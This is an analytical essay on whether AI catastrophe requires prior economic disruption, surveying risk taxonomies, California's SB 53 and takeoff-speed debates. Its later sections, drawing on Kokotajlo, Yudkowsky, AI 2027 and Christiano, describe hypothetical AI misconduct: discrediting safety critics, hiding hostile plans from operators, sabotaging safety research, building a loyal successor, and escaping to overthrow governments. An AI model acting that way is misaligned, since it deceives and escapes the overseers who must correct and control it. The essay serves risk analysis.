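# Whether economic disruption is necessary for catastrophic risk from AI

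## What would it mean for catastrophe to require economic disruption?

People often conflate two worries about artificial intelligence (AI). The first is that AI may disrupt the economy by putting people out of work, shifting income from workers to the owners of machines, or setting off a financial crash. The second is that AI may cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of essential systems, or a lasting loss of human control. Some writers think economic disruption must come before catastrophe. Others think a catastrophe could happen while most people still have their jobs and monthly economic statistics look ordinary.

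The disagreement matters mostly because it affects whether economic statistics can warn of a catastrophe. Statistical offices already publish figures on unemployment, wages and output. If a catastrophe can only come through economic upheaval, stable figures mean that none is imminent, and governments can wait until the figures change before acting. If it can come some other way, the figures may stay stable until the day it happens, so governments would need other warning signs.

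### Four kinds of disruption

Economic disruption here means large and rapid changes that AI causes in employment, wages, output growth or financial stability. These changes need not happen together.

Job loss is a familiar form of economic disruption, but it can be hard to detect. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, Chen (2026) models how very fast AI adoption could produce a recession, and distinguishes three ways it can hurt workers. Firms can lay people off, keep them but pay them less because AI gives the employer an alternative, or stop hiring. The hiring slowdown probably happens first and is the hardest to spot, because the jobs never appear.

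The labour share, which is total pay divided by total output, can fall without anyone losing a job. For example, if output grows by 10% in a year and total pay grows by 2%, a labour share of 60% drops below 56%. Chen calls the difference between the two growth rates (8 percentage points here) "Ghost GDP", meaning output that shows up in the national accounts but not in pay packets.

Economic disruption could also mean accelerating growth. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suggests that powerful AI might sustain growth of 10–20% a year. An economy doubles in about seven years at 10% and in under four at 20%.

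Financial crisis is the last of the four. Chen points to roughly $2.5 trillion of private credit worldwide and $13 trillion of American mortgages, where lenders have assumed that white-collar incomes will stay steady. If AI undercut those incomes, the loans would go bad. But markets could also crash because AI turned out to be weaker than people had thought and investments in it failed to pay off. A crash of that kind would be little evidence that humans were about to lose control of AI.

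Economic disruption can include a boom as well as a bust. Amodei expects very fast growth and heavy job loss at the same time, and has predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Someone watching only for a fall in output would miss that kind of disruption.

### Three endpoints

"Catastrophe" needs the same treatment. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sets the bar at something like several million deaths, or severe disruption of the world's social and political order. An existential catastrophe is the narrower and worse case from which humanity could not recover. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide it into three endpoints:

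- extinction, in which no living humans remain;
- irreversible collapse, in which people survive but permanently lose the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation;
- permanent disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading, along with any realistic way of getting it back.

Much of their paper warns against assuming that one kind of harm leads to another. Wrecking the global economy need not destroy civilisation, and the fall of civilisation need not kill everyone, because people live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees. Disempowerment differs from the other two because it might not require an acute disaster, and could happen to a population that is large, healthy and materially well off.

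Pairing four kinds of disruption with three endpoints gives at least twelve different claims about which outcome requires which change, and some are more plausible than others. It is implausible that an engineered disease could wipe people out only after the labour share had fallen, but much more plausible that the labour share would have to fall as people slowly handed the running of the world over to AI.

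### Four readings of "requires"

One thing is a necessary condition for another when the second cannot happen without the first. Fire needs oxygen, for example, but the presence of oxygen is little reason to expect a fire. If catastrophe required economic disruption, the main practical benefit would be that we could rule out catastrophe while the economy was calm. Disruption would only show that one requirement had been met.

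People who say that catastrophe requires disruption may have any of four claims in mind.

| Reading | The claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Every path from AI to catastrophe runs through economic disruption | One credible path with no economic step in it |
| Timing | Disruption always comes earlier, whether or not it does any of the causing | One credible case in which catastrophe strikes while the economy is still ordinary |
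| Evidential | An undisturbed economy is a reason to think the danger is low | A showing that the economy would look just as calm on the eve of a catastrophe as at any other time |
| Identity | The disruption is itself the catastrophe | A showing that even extreme economic change falls short of catastrophic harm |

The causal reading implies the timing reading, since causes come before their effects, but not the reverse. A barometer falls before a storm without causing it, because both follow from the same drop in air pressure. Similarly, improving AI might first automate a great deal of office work and later make a catastrophe possible. The economic disruption would then be a good warning sign of the catastrophe, although the lost jobs played no part in causing it.

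The evidential reading, that a calm economy is evidence of safety, is weaker than either of these and can be true even if both are false. It also comes in degrees, because the evidence can be strong or weak. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is close to causing a catastrophe, and that a calm economy is half as likely if it is close as if it is not. Seeing a calm economy should lower the forecaster's estimate to a little over 5%. If a calm economy were nine-tenths as likely, the estimate would fall only to about 9%.

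On the identity reading, some economic changes are bad enough to count as catastrophes themselves. That would make disruption sufficient for catastrophe in those cases, but it leaves open whether other catastrophes can happen without disruption. So unlike the other readings, this one isn't really a claim about what catastrophe requires.

### What one counterexample settles

A single credible path to catastrophe without economic disruption would refute the causal reading, and Chin describes a candidate. In Chin's route for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model has the relevant capability, someone releases a weapon, and large numbers of people are injured or die. Chin classes this route as intentional, linear and first-order, meaning that a person acts deliberately and the harm follows directly. None of the stages requires job losses or bank failures.

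A defender of the causal reading could reply that this path is not credible. Chin noted in September 2025 that nobody had yet credibly claimed that AI models were suggesting previously unknown routes to a biological weapon. But an attacker could do a great deal of damage by a known route, so Chin's point doesn't rule out the path. The defender could also reply that any AI able to help this much would already have severely disrupted the economy. That may be true, but it is the timing reading, and accepting it means giving up the claim that economic disruption is a step in causing the catastrophe.

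What the counterexample leaves untouched is how likely the path is. The chance of a catastrophe splits into two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe with prior disruption) + P(catastrophe without it)

The claim that disruption is necessary means that the last term, the risk of catastrophe without disruption, is exactly zero. Any credible path to catastrophe without disruption makes that term larger than zero, but doesn't establish its size. Suppose the total risk is 10% and the last term contributes 0.1 percentage points. The necessity claim is then false, but 99% of the risk still comes with economic warning, so it would be sensible for a government to watch the economy. If the last term contributed nine of the ten points, 90% of the risk would come without that warning. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly separate existential outcomes that follow a civilisation-scale disaster from those that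 don't, and insist that anyone who drops the second part must openly assume it is zero.

The weapons path is also a limited counterexample. It ends in mass death, which is enough for a catastrophe as defined above. It does not by itself lead to permanent disempowerment or to extinction, which would require something to reach every scattered group of survivors. Someone could accept the counterexample for catastrophes in general and still hold that extinction and permanent disempowerment require economic disruption. Both that view and its denial would need a separate argument.

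### Precondition, contributor, consequence

The necessity claim looks true if we count economic disruption whenever it occurs, including when the catastrophe causes it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) points out that the quarantines and lockdowns of the COVID-19 pandemic caused a global recession, and that the disease still killed millions. A deliberately engineered pandemic would presumably bring a worse recession. Yearly figures would then show mass death and economic collapse together, as they would for almost any event of that size, since hardly anything could kill hundreds of millions of people without affecting employment.

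But in that story the recession is a consequence of the attack. It starts after the attacker has released the pathogen, so it can't be a precondition for the attack or a warning of it. If the order doesn't matter, the claim that catastrophe and disruption go together is close to trivially true, and it is useless to anyone hoping for advance warning.

A contributing factor falls between the two, making an outcome more likely without being necessary for it. Amodei describes such a factor when he worries that job loss and concentrated wealth may force societies to deal with AI's other dangers amid public anger and perhaps civil unrest. Chin gives mass unemployment as an example of a first-order effect that might lead to the second-order effects of political instability and social breakdown. Neither claim implies that catastrophe requires unemployment. In a footnote, Chen calls macroeconomic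 crisis and loss of control logically independent, meaning that either could happen without the other, but one could still make the other more likely.

A recession can result from one disaster and contribute to a worse one. For example, an attack with an engineered pathogen could cause a pandemic and then a recession that leaves the survivors too poor and disorganised to rebuild, which would contribute to irreversible collapse. So anyone asking whether economic disruption was necessary has to specify which outcome they mean.

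### Where published classifications put economic harm

Researchers' lists of AI risks mostly don't present economic disruption as necessary for every catastrophe, which suggests that researchers don't think it is.

Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) sorted catastrophic AI risks into four groups by source. Malicious use is when people deliberately use AI to do harm. The AI race is competition that pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe AI systems or hand control to them. Organisational risks are accidents, such as those at Chernobyl and on the Challenger space shuttle. Rogue AIs are systems with goals that humans no longer control. The causes are, respectively, intentional, structural (arising from incentives that no single actor chose), accidental and internal to the AI.

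The paper places mass unemployment under the AI race, one of its four groups of risks. Companies that keep human workers lose business to companies that replace them, so replacement spreads even if no one wants it. Even if the unemployed are well provided for, people hand more functions to AI because it is convenient, stop learning the skills they would need to take those functions back, and come to depend on systems they no longer direct. Economic change is thus one route to a loss of control, and the other three groups have their own routes. The paper does judge that a failure to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. This doesn't support an economic precondition, because those races include military ones, and a company racing to release an unsafe system could cause a disaster well before unemployment rose.

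Amodei lists economic disruption as a separate risk, the fourth of five. The other four are AI systems that act against human interests on their own, misuse by people who want to destroy, misuse by people who want to seize power, and a catch-all category of indirect effects. He asks the reader to imagine AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The economic risk is that this country could do severe harm through mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of wealth, even if it posed no security threat and simply took part in the world economy. This framing treats the economic risk as separable from the security risks, which would make little sense if the security risks required economic disruption.

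However, under the economic heading Amodei also describes a kind of disempowerment in which a few people grow so rich that ordinary citizens lose their influence over government, which is close to the identity reading. He also says in a footnote that he expects many of the social effects of powerful AI to lag a few years behind the technology. If he is right, that counts against the timing reading.

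Amodei's later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, applies this separation to policy. It proposes that outside testers examine the most powerful models for four dangers (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and that governments gain the power to block a model on those grounds alone. The essay treats job displacement as a macroeconomic issue, with remedies such as wage insurance and income support, so a model that threatened millions of jobs but posed none of the four dangers would pass.

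None of the six catastrophic risks that Chin analyses is economic, while Sienicki and Sienicki list economic and logistical disruption as one of several overlapping channels, alongside infrastructure failure, military escalation and others. These classifications are fairly weak evidence about whether catastrophe requires economic disruption, because risks that researchers find easy to describe separately may still occur together.

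### A legal definition

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, places duties on companies that train the largest AI models. Most of those duties depend on the bill's definition of "catastrophic risk", which has three parts that a risk must satisfy together.

The harm must be large: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must arise from a single incident. And in that incident the model must have done at least one of three things:

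- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

Ordinary job loss would not count, and neither would a falling labour share or a burst of growth. A company that replaces its staff with AI does none of the three listed things, and layoffs spread over thousands of firms and several years are not a single incident. Lost wages could arguably count as lost property, since the statute covers intangible as well as tangible property, but the other two requirements would still have to be met.

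If a model working unsupervised stole more than $1 billion from banks in one operation, the theft would meet every part of the definition. A developer that discovered it would have 15 days to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In this case, the economic loss measures the size of the harm rather than being a precondition for it.

The thresholds are far below the scale of catastrophe that most of this debate concerns. A billion dollars is about one thirty-thousandth of a year's output in the United States, so an incident could count as catastrophic under California law without noticeably changing any national economic statistic. A depression that began with lawful layoffs could also put millions out of work and not meet the definition.

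## Could AI take control before the economy changes?

People might lose control of AI while the world economy is still growing at its usual pace. Daniel Kokotajlo argued this in detail in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). Forecasters at the time often used economic growth to define milestones in AI progress. One common definition of "transformative AI" was software that could make the world economy grow ten times as fast, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had defined a slow takeoff by how quickly world output doubled. Kokotajlo thought growth was a poor guide to the date that matters most.

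That date is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Nothing visibly bad has to happen on it. It could be the day a company finishes training a dangerous system, or years earlier if weaker AI systems had already made the outcome hard to change. The economic change he compares it with is a clear acceleration in the growth of world output, from about 3% a year to 9% or more, so his argument leaves open whether job losses or a financial crash would come before the loss of control.

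### Two effects of one cause

Kokotajlo starts from the claim that faster growth would be an effect of better AI. Fusion power or mining in space could also speed up the economy in principle, but he thought that unlikely within twenty years. Losing control of AI would be an effect of better AI too. Neither effect has to cause the other, so their order depends on when AI gains the abilities needed for each, and on how long each takes to follow once those abilities exist. The loss of control comes first if

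T(control) + L(control) < T(growth) + L(growth)

where T is the date when AI has the necessary abilities and L is the lag before the effect. Suppose AI that could speed up growth arrives in 2028 and takes five years to spread through the economy, so growth accelerates in 2033. AI that could take control arrives in 2031 and needs one year. People then lose control in 2032, a year before growth picks up, even though the economically useful AI came three years earlier.

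Kokotajlo argues that anyone who expects the two dates to fall close together must show that the two sets of abilities are closely related and that the lags are similar. This is a good reply to someone who is sure that growth must come first. But not knowing the four numbers is no reason to expect either order, and Kokotajlo accepts that the point of no return could come years after growth accelerates. He called an early point of no return "reasonably likely" in the essay, but in a later review of it he wrote that the point of no return would probably come first, and that most of the risk from AI lies in cases where it does. To support that stronger claim, one would need some reason to think that AI will be able to take control early, or could do it quickly.

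The growth lag has the most evidence behind it. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kokotajlo's essay, cited a textbook by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt on technologies such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer. Firms had to reorganise at great cost before they could use these technologies well, and the technologies may at first have lowered output, productivity and employment. If AI follows the same pattern, faster growth could be slow to arrive. But an early fall in output and employment would also be economic disruption. The evidence therefore supports Kokotajlo on growth but weakens any broader claim that the economy would look undisturbed.

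### Routes to an early loss of control

Kokotajlo listed nine ways in which control could go first, the last being whatever he had failed to think of.

The best-known route is for AI to become good at AI research and rapidly improve itself. Kokotajlo imagines that the important skills are closely linked, so AI goes from being unable to do anything important, to doing everything badly and expensively, to doing everything well and cheaply. Growth would then accelerate shortly after the point of no return, too late to serve as a warning. He adds that if the skills are not closely linked, those that speed up growth could come before or after those that threaten control, so growth is a poor guide either way. Only the case with linked skills implies that loss of control comes first, though, and only if a takeover is quicker than an economic boom.

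A second route is a political or military takeover by an AI system. The skills for politics or war might be easier to develop than the skills for speeding up the whole world economy, and a takeover might also be quicker. To raise world growth, companies would have to design and test new products and robots, build factories and chip plants, and compete with established firms that have already paid for theirs. By comparison, Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Some wars take much longer, as Kokotajlo notes. Nobody has seen an AI system attempt a takeover, so any estimate of how long one would take is a guess.

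An AI system might not need to seize anything if it could neutralise the people who want to stop it, whom Kokotajlo described in 2020 as a tiny group of researchers who wrote blog posts. If the method used to make the system safe had failed, the system would only have to persuade those in power that the method had worked and that the critics were paranoid. Many respected people would already be telling them this, and the AI could support those people. Rival AI systems might cooperate, since they would all benefit from silencing the critics.

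Persuasion of this kind could be much quicker than rebuilding the economy, but the opposition has grown since then. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that Christiano, by then on the board of OpenAI, wanted AI companies to stop working on algorithms immediately. An AI system trying to discredit its critics today would have to discredit people inside the institutions that build it.

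In a cold war between superpowers, governments might keep most of the best AI research off the market. Growth then wouldn't accelerate, even though the technology to accelerate it existed, because nobody could buy it. Hoarding technology in this way lengthens the growth lag but doesn't make a takeover any easier, so it would lead to AI taking control before the economy changes only in combination with some other route.

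Finally, research tools might improve faster than companies can put them to use. Researchers could use the first tools to build several better generations before the first had spread widely enough to lift world growth, and one of those later generations could take control soon after it was finished. There is now some evidence that AI is speeding up AI research inside at least one company. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. How far this can go is disputed. A July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that limits on parallel work could delay runaway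 progress even after AI automates research.

The remaining routes involve people more directly. A company or government that dismisses the risks of AI might use AI to win the argument about them. AI persuasion might damage public debate so badly that society could no longer deal with the problem. Or someone might cause an existential catastrophe. Kokotajlo wrote that dozens of actors could already cause such a catastrophe, while none could accelerate world growth. He named none of these actors, and "dozens" looks too high because only nine countries have nuclear weapons.

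He called the argument inconclusive and a strong opinion that he held lightly, and he accepted that scenarios in which growth comes first are also plausible.

### Why one expensive AI might matter first

New AI abilities tend to appear first in systems that are expensive to run, and the price falls later. To speed up the whole economy, AI would have to do many jobs more cheaply than people. But Kokotajlo suggests that a single very capable system costing $1 million a day could become the power behind a political faction.

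At that price, the system costs $365 million a year. To pay for itself in an ordinary office, it would have to replace about 3,650 workers earning $100,000 each. A government or political movement might find it cheap, since good strategic advice could be worth billions to them and they would need only one adviser. The AI could therefore gain influence over powerful people while having almost no effect on employment.

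How long this period would last depends on how fast the price falls. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of AI progress, cites an estimate that the cost of a given level of AI ability falls about 50-fold a year. At that rate, an AI that costs $1 million a day would cost $20,000 a day after one year and $400 after two, which is what a worker on $100,000 a year costs per working day. For about two years, plus however long employers took to adopt it, the AI could advise rulers but would not replace their clerks.

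So far, employers have kept their staff mainly because AI has been unreliable, not because it has been expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's most expensive subscription cost $200 a month, far less than a salary. A future system might cost much more to run, but the claim that a very capable AI would be too expensive for ordinary work for long enough to matter is supported only by argument.

### The conquest precedent

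Kokotajlo gives the European conquests as a historical case in which power changed hands before growth accelerated. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They also dominated the oceans, and controlled or coerced many of the coastal kingdoms of Africa and Asia that they didn't rule. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from about 1760, and world growth rose sharply only around 1850. Kokotajlo thinks something like a point of no return had already passed by 1700. It was fairly clear by then which civilisation would dominate the world, though nobody could have known in 1000 which one would, if any, and the people losing out could do little to change it.

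If the dates are roughly right, the gap was about 150 years. Christiano described a slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Dividing 150 years by those factors gives a gap of 18 months to 15 years, though there is no particular reason for the gap to shrink in proportion.

Cortés's conquest of the Aztecs shows that a group can gain lasting control over others while world output stays on its previous trend. It also shows that a modest advantage can be enough. Cortés won largely by allying with Tlaxcala and other rivals of the Aztec capital, and their soldiers made up most of his army. A footnote in *AI 2027* uses the same episode to explain why officials might fear an escaped AI system that allied with a foreign power.

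But the conquests are a poor precedent for taking control without disrupting the economy. In the same essay, Kokotajlo recommends a history book on how quickly and dramatically colonialism reshaped the world economy. Conquered peoples lost land, labour and wealth long before 1850, though world averages don't show this. The example counts against the idea that growth must speed up before control is lost, but it doesn't show that control can be lost without disrupting employment, trade and finance.

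The ships and guns Europeans used for conquest were also different technologies from the steam engines and factories that later produced economic growth. AI is a general technology, and the same system might be able to plan a military campaign and run a factory. If so, the abilities needed for conquest and growth would arrive together.

Kokotajlo raised similar caveats himself. He warned against relying heavily on such analogies and called this one far from perfect, partly because it was unclear what in the colonial era corresponded to a failure to align AI. He also wondered whether computers and the internet were the modern equivalent of ships, and AI of the steam engine, which would mean that the conquest stage was already under way. He later wrote that he took seriously an objection Christiano had to the precedent, but he did not explain what it was.

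### World output on trend until the end

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, took a more extreme position in 2021. Kokotajlo thought humans might lose control to AI before growth accelerated, and that a boom could still follow. Yudkowsky expected no boom. He thought world output would grow at around 5% a year until an AI system killed everyone almost simultaneously.

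Regulation could hold back the economic benefits of AI. Yudkowsky pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the time went on bureaucracy. Faster design would therefore change little. An AI that could drive a car would still need permission to use the roads, and being able to drive wouldn't help it get permission. Regulation could continue to delay the benefits until AI was powerful enough to get round the regulators. Kokotajlo later added this possibility to his own list.

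Yudkowsky also thought that impact depends on thresholds. A system with 95% of the technology of a later one might have far less than 10% of its effect. Chimpanzees share most of the biology of the human brain but have far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the planet. Christiano had already replied to this example by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting apes for usefulness, whereas AI developers want useful systems, so usefulness should rise more smoothly in AI. Yudkowsky answered that the human case still shows that a fairly small change in design can hugely widen abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for.

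An AI might also hide what it can do. Suppose it could conceal 95% of a hostile plan from its operators. They would probably catch it if it acted, so it would behave well and wait until it was confident of concealing everything. Then it could act. A slight improvement in its ability to hide would have changed its behaviour completely. Until then, its operators would have seen a well-behaved system, and the change would not appear in national accounts.

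These arguments show that steady technical progress need not produce steady effects on the world. Yudkowsky said he was offering them as possibilities his opponents hadn't ruled out, and they work well for that purpose. They don't show that a sudden end is likely, and he had no direct evidence for the last step, in which a completely concealed AI attacks.

Regulation has mattered less for software than for vaccines or cars. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, needed no regulator's approval, and Kokotajlo (2026) noted in April that its annualised revenue had reached over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. That is only about one twelve-thousandth of American output, so a product can spread very fast through one profession while national growth stays close to trend.

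### More ways to be useful than to take over

One reason to expect economic growth to speed up first is that there may be a few ways for AI to take control but vastly more ways for it to be useful, so some of the useful ones should come first and show up in growth. In the version of *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, Kokotajlo replies that being useful is much easier than speeding up world growth, which would require AI to automate an unusually large share of the tasks that people do. He supposes that the share is 30%, and says it doesn't seem crazy that by then AI would also have automated enough tasks to make at least one route to a loss of control possible.

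The reply defeats the objection as stated, because a system that translates menus or writes advertisements is useful without visibly affecting world output. Whether a takeover could come first depends on how many tasks AI must master to accelerate growth, compared with how many it must master to take control. The number of useful applications is weak evidence about that comparison.

This argument is much less convincing as a reason to expect AI to take control before the economy changes. Suppose a takeover needs five particular skills and AI masters tasks in random order. When it has mastered 30% of all tasks, the chance that it has all five skills is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. Kokotajlo's view therefore requires AI to master the dangerous skills early. That is plausible, because programming, hacking, persuasion and planning all happen on computers, where AI has advanced fastest, while much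 of the economy consists of physical work. But if a takeover also needed robots or factories, the dangerous skills would include some that AI masters last. The 30% figure is itself an underived assumption.

At most, the reply shows that AI might be able to take control at about the time it could speed up growth. Which happened first would depend on how long each took once it was possible. If companies had actually automated 30% of human tasks by that date, employment or wages would already have changed greatly, whatever had happened to output.

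A related objection is that major commercial uses of AI should at least come before a loss of control, and that the market value of AI companies would reflect those uses. Kokotajlo largely agreed, calling company valuations a significantly better measure than world output. By August 2026, he and his colleagues were using the leading AI developer's revenue as one of three ways to forecast when AI would automate programming (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). His position therefore allows for economic warning signs within the AI industry well before national statistics change.

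### Three dates in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues worked these ideas into a month-by-month story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research and keeps its best systems in-house. In September 2027 it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned, and staff catch it sabotaging safety research. The following month, a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using it. In one of the two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to do so, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's interests.

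| Date in this ending | Who has control | State of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | People can still shut Agent-4 down | AI does 25% of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, and unemployment is up 1% in a year |
| December 2027 | Probably the last month in which people could have kept control | "GDP is ballooning" |
| Mid-2028 | Agent-5 has nearly complete autonomy | Agent-5 reaches the public, people lose their jobs and growth becomes extreme |
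| 2029 | AI systems have captured political institutions | Robots fill special economic zones, and most people live on a generous basic income or only pretend to work |
| Mid-2030 | AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons | Robot factories have spread across much of the planet |

People lose control of AI around the end of 2027. The economic transformation begins in the first half of 2028, and the deaths come about two and a half years after the loss of control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also separates the time until the point of no return, the time until a visible takeover, and the time until everyone is dead.

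The economy is hardly normal in December 2027, however. Output is already growing very fast, the stock market has had a historic boom, and companies had nearly stopped hiring new programmers by July. Unemployment gives no warning, because the 1% rise leaves it well within its historical range and economists still disagree about AI's effect on it. Someone watching growth and share prices would know that something large was happening, but not that people were about to lose control.

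In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 the opposite way, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. Both endings share the same history up to the vote, so their economic statistics on that day are identical, and the committee could not have used them to tell which ending it was choosing.

AI 2027 describes a scenario in which people permanently lose control of their future before the main economic transformation, but extinction happens only after it. In December 2027, the AI system Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but it holds back because people could still shut it down, and they still have nuclear weapons and more physical power. By 2030, a huge economic change has given AI its own factories and robots, which helps make extinction possible because AI no longer needs human workers.

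None of this is evidence that events would unfold in this order, because a scenario can show that its steps fit together but not how likely they are. AI 2027 assumes the lags between events, including the few weeks between Agent-5's first use inside the company and the loss of control.

### What the authors changed afterwards

Readers often took the title of *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AI to match people in every area, but their median dates were somewhat later. They then revised their forecasts repeatedly.

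*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, the period from fully automated programming to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), which the scenario places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

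By August the authors estimated that real progress was at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* they also lowered their estimate of the probability of very fast takeoffs, after adding to their model the time a company needs to train new systems before it can benefit from better methods. They acknowledged some wrong predictions, including that China would merge its AI projects, which it apparently had not done. From then on, all their forecasts assumed that AI would advance as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

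They changed their minds again after METR estimated Anthropic's progress. In November Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. All the authors now expect that an AI that can replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

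Forecasts that move this much on one report deserve some caution. Mowshowitz gives the AI researcher a less than 50% chance of arriving in 2027, and thinks it possible but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return that year. In a debate summarised in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%.

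All these revisions concern when AI will gain certain abilities, and are little help in estimating how long a takeover or an economic boom would take to follow. If one system could soon do all white-collar work, including research, programming and strategy, AI might gain the abilities needed for rapid growth and for taking control at almost the same time. Whether a takeover or a boom came first would then depend mainly on how long each took to follow. There is no evidence about how long an AI system would take to overthrow a government, although there are centuries of evidence about how long a new technology takes to change an economy.

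Christiano's latest forecast assumes that the second lag could be very short. Some years ago, Kokotajlo reported that Christiano expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, partly because companies could bring AI products to market unusually quickly. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano now sees a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year, unless development slows. Constantin reports that Christiano puts the chance of an actual takeover in the next year at about 10%.

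*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) outlines the scenario Christiano has in mind. A group of AI agents inside an AI company gains effective control of the company and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of copies take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet, then overthrow the American government. Christiano thinks this could plausibly happen within 6 to 12 months, but stresses that the timing is very uncertain. No step requires AI to have already replaced workers in the wider economy or raised output. The steps after the agents escape are supported only by argument. For faster growth to come first here, the growth rate of the world economy would have to triple within a year.

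## Would AI automate ordinary work first?

Christiano's latest forecast allows for an AI takeover within a year, but his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* is the best-known argument that AI would transform the economy well before any AI system became overwhelmingly powerful. Other researchers have since reached similar conclusions from economic data. If they are right, most people would notice the change in their own workplaces years before such a system existed.

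### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Christiano turned his view into a test. He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. If output doubles in n years, it grows on average by 2^(1/n) − 1 a year, which gives these rates:

| Time for world output to double | Average growth per year |
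|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The world economy now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate. Christiano predicts that output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. If annual growth were 10%, 15%, 25% and 40% before reaching 100%, output would more than double in the first four years, and his prediction would hold. If growth were instead 3%, 3%, 5% and 20% before reaching 100%, output would rise by only about a third in those four years, and his prediction would fail.

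Christiano calls the first path a slow takeoff. The name is confusing because AI changes the world sooner on that path. "Slow" describes the approach to the most powerful systems, during which the world economy would grow far faster than it ever has.

He argues that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because it is easier to build. The slightly worse one would affect growth and military strength almost as much. The same reasoning applies to each weaker version, so AI's effects would increase gradually. He thought an AI too weak to double output in a year might still increase it by 50%, and that this AI would probably arrive years before one that could double it.

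Yudkowsky's point about thresholds is an objection to the second step, and he and Christiano debated it at length (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Christiano replies that technology normally improves gradually, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. He applies the same reasoning to AI that improves itself, arguing that there will be AI that is mediocre at this before there is AI that is great at it.

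Historical comparisons don't settle the question because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, there are enough of them to support almost any conclusion. Christiano cites the steady improvement of chess programs, ships and computers, while Yudkowsky cites Bitcoin, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the Go program AlphaGo, which did not improve steadily.

As Kokotajlo argued, people could lose control of AI before growth accelerated even if Christiano's prediction came true. The prediction compares two rates of growth and does not cover this point of no return. Christiano links growth to the point of no return by treating growth as a good indicator of AI's other large effects, including military advantages. The argument that economic changes would give warning depends on this extra assumption.

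Whether AI would automate ordinary work first also depends on how quickly it improves. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), estimated the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Assuming that fully capable AI arrives by 2100, he gave roughly even odds that the gap would be less than three years, and a one in four chance that it would be less than one. He warned that his numbers were not robust. If the gap were three years, many firms could replace some of their staff before the most powerful systems arrived, but few could if it were less than one.

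### Why research might be hard to automate

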